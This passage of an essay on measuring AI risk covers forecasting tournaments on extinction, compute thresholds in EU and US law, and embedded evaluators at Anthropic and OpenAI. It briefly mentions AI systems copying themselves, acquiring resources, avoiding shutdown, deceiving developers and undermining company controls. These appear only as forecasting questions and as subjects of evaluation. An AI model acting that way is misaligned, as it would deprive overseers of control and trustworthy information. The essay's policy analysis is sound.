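The experts' final extinction figure comes from just 29 people. Their median halved during the tournament, which cut the gap between the groups from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6. The ratio barely changed, and the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that ratios matter more in a cost-benefit calculation, while percentage points matter more to someone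 who wants to bring the risk below a fixed level such as 5%.

People who predicted others' answers well also tended to give lower risks, but this is at most thin evidence for trusting the lower figures. The best fifth of predictors consisted of 16 superforecasters and 5 experts. Superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups predicted experts about equally well. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so their scores may reflect how well they know each other.

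The groups differed less about what to do. When the organizers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### Why the groups disagree

In April and May 2023 the institute organised a follow-up with 22 people. Eleven were sceptics about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were worried experts, recruited through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the wider effective altruism community. They had eight weeks to read, argue and look for questions that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and moved from a 0.10% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 to 0.12%. The median worried participant spent 31 hours and moved from 25% to 20%. Debate accounted for little of even this movement. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three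 said it was because policymakers and the public had begun paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested four explanations for the disagreement. It found moderate evidence against the idea that the two sides had misunderstood each other, since each could summarize the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years also explained little of the disagreement. One of the best short-term questions was whether independent evaluators would find, by 2030, that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap.

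Longer-term expectations explained more of the disagreement. Both sides thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a severe outcome, such as extinction or a halving of the population, over the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing, although comparing the headline figures of 0.12% and 20% makes it look like a disagreement about whether AI is dangerous.

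The two sides also began from different assumptions, which are hard to score. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds, so people's estimates may depend partly on what their peers believe.

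### Checking the short-term forecasts

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate overall, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat a formula that assumed nothing would change, or one that continued the existing trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change formula, but not that it beat the trend formula.

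Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks (MATH, MMLU and QuALITY), superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts. The experts were less wrong on all four questions, but the questions are related, because faster progress than expected would make all four results surprising.

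They also do not show that the experts were better judges of technology in general. Both groups overestimated progress in clean energy, the experts by more. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. One plausible reading is that specialists expect their own field to move fast, which happened to be right for AI.

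Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covered a shorter period and a more worried group. The group's median forecast was mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research, and three-quarters of respondents gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. In the tournament's data, however, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. A good record on short-term questions therefore does little to help choose between the estimates of 0.38% and 3%.

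### A panel that keeps answering

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project to collect monthly forecasts from more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In its ninth round, in May and June 2026, panellists forecast AI catastrophes under different assumptions about progress. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of people within a five-year period by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. Stating the assumed rate of progress removes one ambiguity of a bare p(doom), but readers still have to judge how likely rapid progress is.

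Experts gave a 62% chance, and superforecasters a 70% chance, that an AI-driven event will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters therefore do not give every AI harm a low probability. The tenth round covered benefits, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* includes a ten-year increase in life expectancy among the possible gains from rapid progress.

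Scoring even a near-term forecast requires rules about what counts. The panel gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count this, because the models were already public. That decision follows the question's exact wording, but the suspension would have counted if the question had been worded slightly differently.

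### Shared errors

Averaging reduces only the errors that people don't share. If each person's error consists of a shared bias b and a personal part with standard deviation s, the mean of N answers has an expected squared error of b² + s²/N. With a shared bias of 5 percentage points and a personal spread of 10, averaging 100 answers reduces the personal part to 1 point but leaves the bias at 5. Both groups shared such a bias on the AI benchmark questions, where they expected slower progress than occurred.

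No standard formula can detect whether people are relying on the same evidence, either. Suppose two people start from even odds and each reaches 70%. Their combined probability should be about 84% if their evidence was entirely separate, but still 70% if they had read the same report. Published forecasts make this problem worse, because later respondents may start from them. Karger recalled a tournament expert whose forecasts came from a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster who objected that this was only one philosopher's opinion. The language models that Kauk questioned may have similarly repeated published polls, on a larger scale.

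An experiment with the public shows how much reference points can change people's estimates. Several hundred people gave a median 2% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. When the researchers showed them the known probabilities of some rare events and asked again, the median fell by a factor of 600,000, to one in 30 million. When the researchers later removed the lowest examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger thought they might only have meant that extinction was very unlikely. The experiment shows that people who answer 2% do not necessarily mean one chance in fifty. At the time of the interview, the institute had not tried this on experts or superforecasters, so the result does not discredit their medians.

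Who takes part can bias the result in either direction. Karger suspected that some of the most worried experts were too busy trying to reduce the risks to join the tournament. Three superforecasters told him they declined because they did not think the risks were serious. Some sociological critics go further and treat AI forecasting, like web forums and career advice, as a way the AI safety community builds shared beliefs. The follow-up study partly supports them, because its worried participants came largely through one network. But the superforecasters are also a close-knit group, and they reached the opposite view, so group membership alone does not show which side is wrong.

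### What the forecasts are for

The effective altruism movement has paid for much of this work, but some of its members think it has been poor value. They estimate that the movement's donors have put close to $100 million into forecasting, and say that nobody can point to a decision that clearly improved as a result, whereas money spent on malaria has visibly saved lives. They suspect that forecasting continues because people in the community enjoy it.

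People at the institute reply that their research has informed AI companies' safety policies and US national security officials, but that they cannot publish most of the details. In one public example, the tournament helped prompt a major funder to invite proposals for better AI benchmarks, because participants expected AI systems to reach top scores on existing benchmarks soon and progress on those benchmarks did not explain the disagreement about risk. This is a modest return for the money, and donors must rely on the institute's own account of the rest.

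Karger makes a better case because his claim is more modest. He argues that people who debate AI policy already rely on some estimate of the risk, and that published forecasts make those estimates visible even if both groups of forecasters are wrong. He advises analysts to run their calculations with each group's number and to be less confident if the conclusion changes. An economist studying the returns to science did this and found that the choice of group changed the result substantially.

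He also concedes that policymakers find it hard to rely on a "black box number" from people recruited online, and easier to use analysts who explain the mechanisms. The tournament's written arguments help because they include claims that an outsider can examine, such as that killing people in remote places would be difficult for an AI and take a lot of resources. But participants wrote millions of words, and most readers see only the researchers' summary.

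### How far the rules reach

A combined forecast comes closer to Porter's mechanical objectivity than a p(doom) does, because anyone with the answers can recompute the median. When a question resolves, a scoring rule also penalizes forecasters who were wrong, as it did for the mathematics olympiad. No outcome will arrive in time to score forecasts of extinction, so reciprocal scoring instead rewards people for predicting their colleagues' forecasts. In Porter's terms, this uses a mechanical rule to measure disciplinary agreement, which the two groups did not reach.

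This may be why the number alone does so little to protect officials from criticism. A member of Congress who approved a dam could point to a formula that every project had to satisfy, but an official who relied on the 3% figure would have to explain why those 29 people in particular should be believed.

Porter's history also offers an argument in forecasters' favour, though they do not appear to have made it. The railroads could challenge the Army Corps of Engineers because its figures depended on assumptions they could question in public, and published forecasts give outsiders a similar opening. One early LEAP question asked what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose a "rapid" scenario as the best description of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress. The two can differ, just as a candidate expected to get 55%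 of the vote may be almost certain to win. Readers pointed out the mistake, and the institute corrected both its report and the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. Readers could identify the error because the question was public and its meaning was clear. It would have been much harder for them to show that an extinction forecast of 3% should have been 1%.

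## Compute thresholds and other numerical rules for AI

A compute threshold makes a developer's legal duties depend on the number of arithmetic operations used in training, so two engineers with the same records and counting rules should get nearly the same answer. Unlike a p(doom) or a tournament forecast, the threshold does not require anyone to estimate the chance of catastrophe.

### Counting operations

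A language model consists largely of parameters, numbers that training adjusts. It learns from text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token takes roughly six operations per parameter, about two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training computation is therefore about 6 × parameters × training tokens. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below the threshold of 10²⁶ in US rules.

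Someone without access to a model can estimate its training compute from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. About a thousand such chips would need a year to reach 10²⁵. But real training runs use only part of a chip's top speed, and an outsider has to guess how much. If 2,500 chips run for a year, they perform 9.8 × 10²⁴ operations at 40% of top speed, just under the EU threshold, and 1.1 × 10²⁵ at 45%, just over it.

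Heim and Koessler acknowledge that there is no standard way to measure training computation. They think the details hardly matter, because the amount used in large training runs has been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 10% disagreement about the count equals less than a month of growth. This argument works for a developer whose next model will be far above the threshold, but not for one whose model is close to it.

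### The thresholds in law

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and hacking. Article 52 lets the provider rebut the presumption by arguing that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can amend the threshold as technology changes.

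In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of safety tests. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, calls the order the first real-world example of a compute threshold. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025.

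States have since adopted the same figure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also uses 10²⁶.

### The case for counting computation

Computation appeals to regulators mainly because they can know it early. A developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas the number of users is unknown until after release. Companies that rent out chips can also check how much computation a customer used without learning how the model works. Heim and Koessler call computation a crude proxy for danger and want to use it only as a first filter to select models for closer evaluation. That evaluation would then determine what protections a model needs.

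Compute thresholds also benefit small developers. When Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he asked whether the law should be based on a system's actual risks instead of its cost and computation. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that regulators would then have to require expensive tests of every new model, which many startups could not afford. A threshold limits the tests to companies that can already pay for huge training runs. The article suggests setting the threshold just above the current generation of models and raising it if tests of the next generation find nothing dangerous.

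A fixed compute threshold protects smaller companies less over time, because computation gets cheaper and they eventually cross a threshold that only the largest companies could once reach. California's revenue test partly offsets this by exempting small companies that train large models from the heaviest duties.

### Does more computation mean more risk?

The computer scientist Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, objected that no government had justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over some other number. She also argued that the relationship between computation and risk is too unstable for any fixed threshold. One of her examples is Llama-3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion.

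The example is less dramatic when the models are compared by computation instead of parameters. Llama-3 8B has less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters, but it was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion, so its training took about a fifth as much computation. Llama-3 8B still did better, but both models were trained with far fewer than 10²⁵ operations, so the example does not show that a threshold would miss the most capable models.

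Heim and Koessler answer that Hooker raises relevant problems but misjudges what thresholds are for. They see a threshold as a first filter, which only has to catch the models where new dangers are likely to appear first, and those have usually been the ones trained with the most computation. Hooker also points out that much smaller models already produce toxic text and leak private data. Transformer accepts that thresholds are a poor tool for many existing harms and would leave those to other rules.

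Compute thresholds work less well once models trained with less computation gain dangerous abilities. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research which found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling the training computation every nine months. At that pace, a developer could match a model trained today with 10²⁵ operations in three years using a sixteenth of the computation, about 6 × 10²³ operations. A threshold fixed at 10²⁵ would miss the new model, while one low enough to include it would also cover many more developers.

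Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically each year to a percentile of the models released, along with an index of several measures. This would keep the threshold up to date, but a developer might not know before training whether the law would cover its model, because that would depend on what its rivals released. The proposal would therefore lose much of the benefit of measuring computation early.

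Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* adds that a threshold gives AI companies another reason to use less computation, which they already want to do because it costs money. Banks, by contrast, generally want to grow even if the law regulates large banks more strictly. Heim and Koessler reply that a developer who cuts computation usually gets a less capable and therefore less risky model. That is true if the training method stays the same, but Hyperdimensional's objection is about companies that find better methods.

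The Hyperdimensional essay resembles Porter's work but relies on James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State*. Scott describes how governments simplify a complicated society to administer it, as France did when it imposed standard measures after its revolution. The essay treats compute thresholds as another such simplification.

### Computation that the count misses

Newer training methods have made compute counts harder to interpret. In a 2025 article written with contributors to Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a model that had additional training in step-by-step reasoning and more processing time for each answer. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and o1 scored 77%. On the hardest questions in a mathematics benchmark, the score rose from 50% to 95%.

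Epoch AI's best guess was that o1's reasoning training used less than 10% as much computation as GPT-4o's pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Using the same amount of computation for more pre-training would have changed the scores very little. OpenAI had not published the figures or confirmed that it built o1 from GPT-4o. Some of the improvement came from the extra thinking time, which is not counted as training computation.

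Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because later fine-tuning usually added about 1%, and at most about 14%, in the cases they knew. This argument soon became outdated. Epoch AI reported that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning compute that started at a tenth of the pre-training total would catch up within four to seven months.

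The EU and California also count the later stages of training. This helps, but the total still understates what a model can do, because an operation spent on reasoning training may improve the model far more than one spent on pre-training.

Developers can also train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", a method called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training computation. Regulators typically count only the student's training, even though the student could not have learned as much without the teacher.

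Even so, Epoch AI does not recommend abandoning thresholds. It expects the most advanced abilities to keep appearing in the models that use the most computation, and a threshold can still help regulators find those models. Transformer suggests counting more kinds of computation or extending the law to any model as capable as those above the threshold. It admits that the second option is "a bit of a fudge". Someone would have to decide which models were equally capable, and a threshold lets regulators avoid that kind of judgment at the first stage.

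### Benchmarks as a legal trigger

A law could instead apply to models that reach a certain score on a test. Heim and Koessler think that capability tests track risk better than computation does, but are harder to carry out and come too late for a first filter. Scores also depend on the test conditions. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o3 scored significantly higher with tools than without them, although its training was the same. A legal trigger based on a benchmark would therefore need rules about tools and thinking time, because a company could otherwise choose conditions that kept its score low.

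The scoring method also matters. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, but scores jumped in versions trained with about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from giving no credit for partly correct answers. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the task 11% of the time. At 95%, it completes the task 60% of the time. This improvement would look modest to a regulator who tracked individual steps, but like the emergence of a dangerous ability to one who tracked completed tasks. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argues that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter in practice.

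### Where judgment returns

A compute threshold comes closer to Porter's mechanical objectivity than the other numbers used in discussions of AI risk, and his history suggests why a regulator might want one. Hooker reports a severe shortage of government staff with technical experience in AI. A regulator short of such staff would struggle to defend its own judgment of a model against the company that built it. It could more easily defend a fixed rule, much as the Army Corps of Engineers could point to its benefit-cost test. But the published arguments for thresholds are mostly about cost and timing, which would be good reasons to use a threshold even if everyone trusted the regulator. Distrust may therefore explain less here than it did in Porter's American cases.

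The rule also leaves room for judgment, including about what to count. A developer might, for example, use 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training, 1 × 10²⁴ for reasoning training and 2.5 × 10²⁴ to generate artificial training text.

| What the developer counts | Total FLOP | Above the EU line? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only, as Heim and Koessler recommend | 7 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Pre-training and reasoning training, the method used for the 2023 US order | 8 × 10²⁴ | No |
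| All three, as the EU does | 1.05 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

The EU's broad definition settles this case, but new training methods will raise new questions about what counts toward the total. Officials also need judgment when a provider tries to rebut the presumption, because no formula determines whether a model is exceptional enough. Someone must also decide when the threshold is out of date. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold. California's Department of Technology reviews the state's definition every year from 2027 but can only recommend changes to the legislature.

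Members of the public usually have to rely on estimates of how much computation went into a model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists computation among the commercially sensitive information the company cannot share publicly. A regulator with the power to demand records can verify the figure, and a company that rents out chips can verify part of it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

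Anthropic's announcement describes a different kind of oversight, which depends on the judgment of people the company lets in. In October 2026, the company gave staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

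This is a change from earlier terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The company could have blocked publication, although it made no redactions.

Under the new terms, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that the use of AI in research caused most of the acceleration. But according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have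 to trust METR's reading of material they cannot see.

A British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused in a letter of 4 December to give the committee the unredacted report because the information could help other AI developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued in September that METR was too small and too close to the company. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges doubts that METR would meet the legal standard of independence for financial auditors. Anthropic no longer has a veto, which answers part of this criticism, and METR's openness about the redactions counts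 in its favour. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, and METR has no comparable legal authority. Gyges notes that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which the company published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week project to examine OpenAI's alignment tests. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce takes no payment and can report which requests OpenAI refused, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

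Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the company's controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a condition that Apollo can publish what they learn from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the project but says it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

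In Porter's terms, these evaluators offer something closer to disciplinary objectivity. They can investigate whether a model deceives its developers, which can't be learned from a count of operations. But outsiders have to trust their expertise and independence, just as Victorian actuaries asked Parliament to trust theirs. Heim and Koessler's plan also needs such judgment, because a threshold only selects the models, and someone must then decide how dangerous they are. A regulator can demand the records behind a developer's count, but the British committee could not obtain the evidence behind METR's conclusions.
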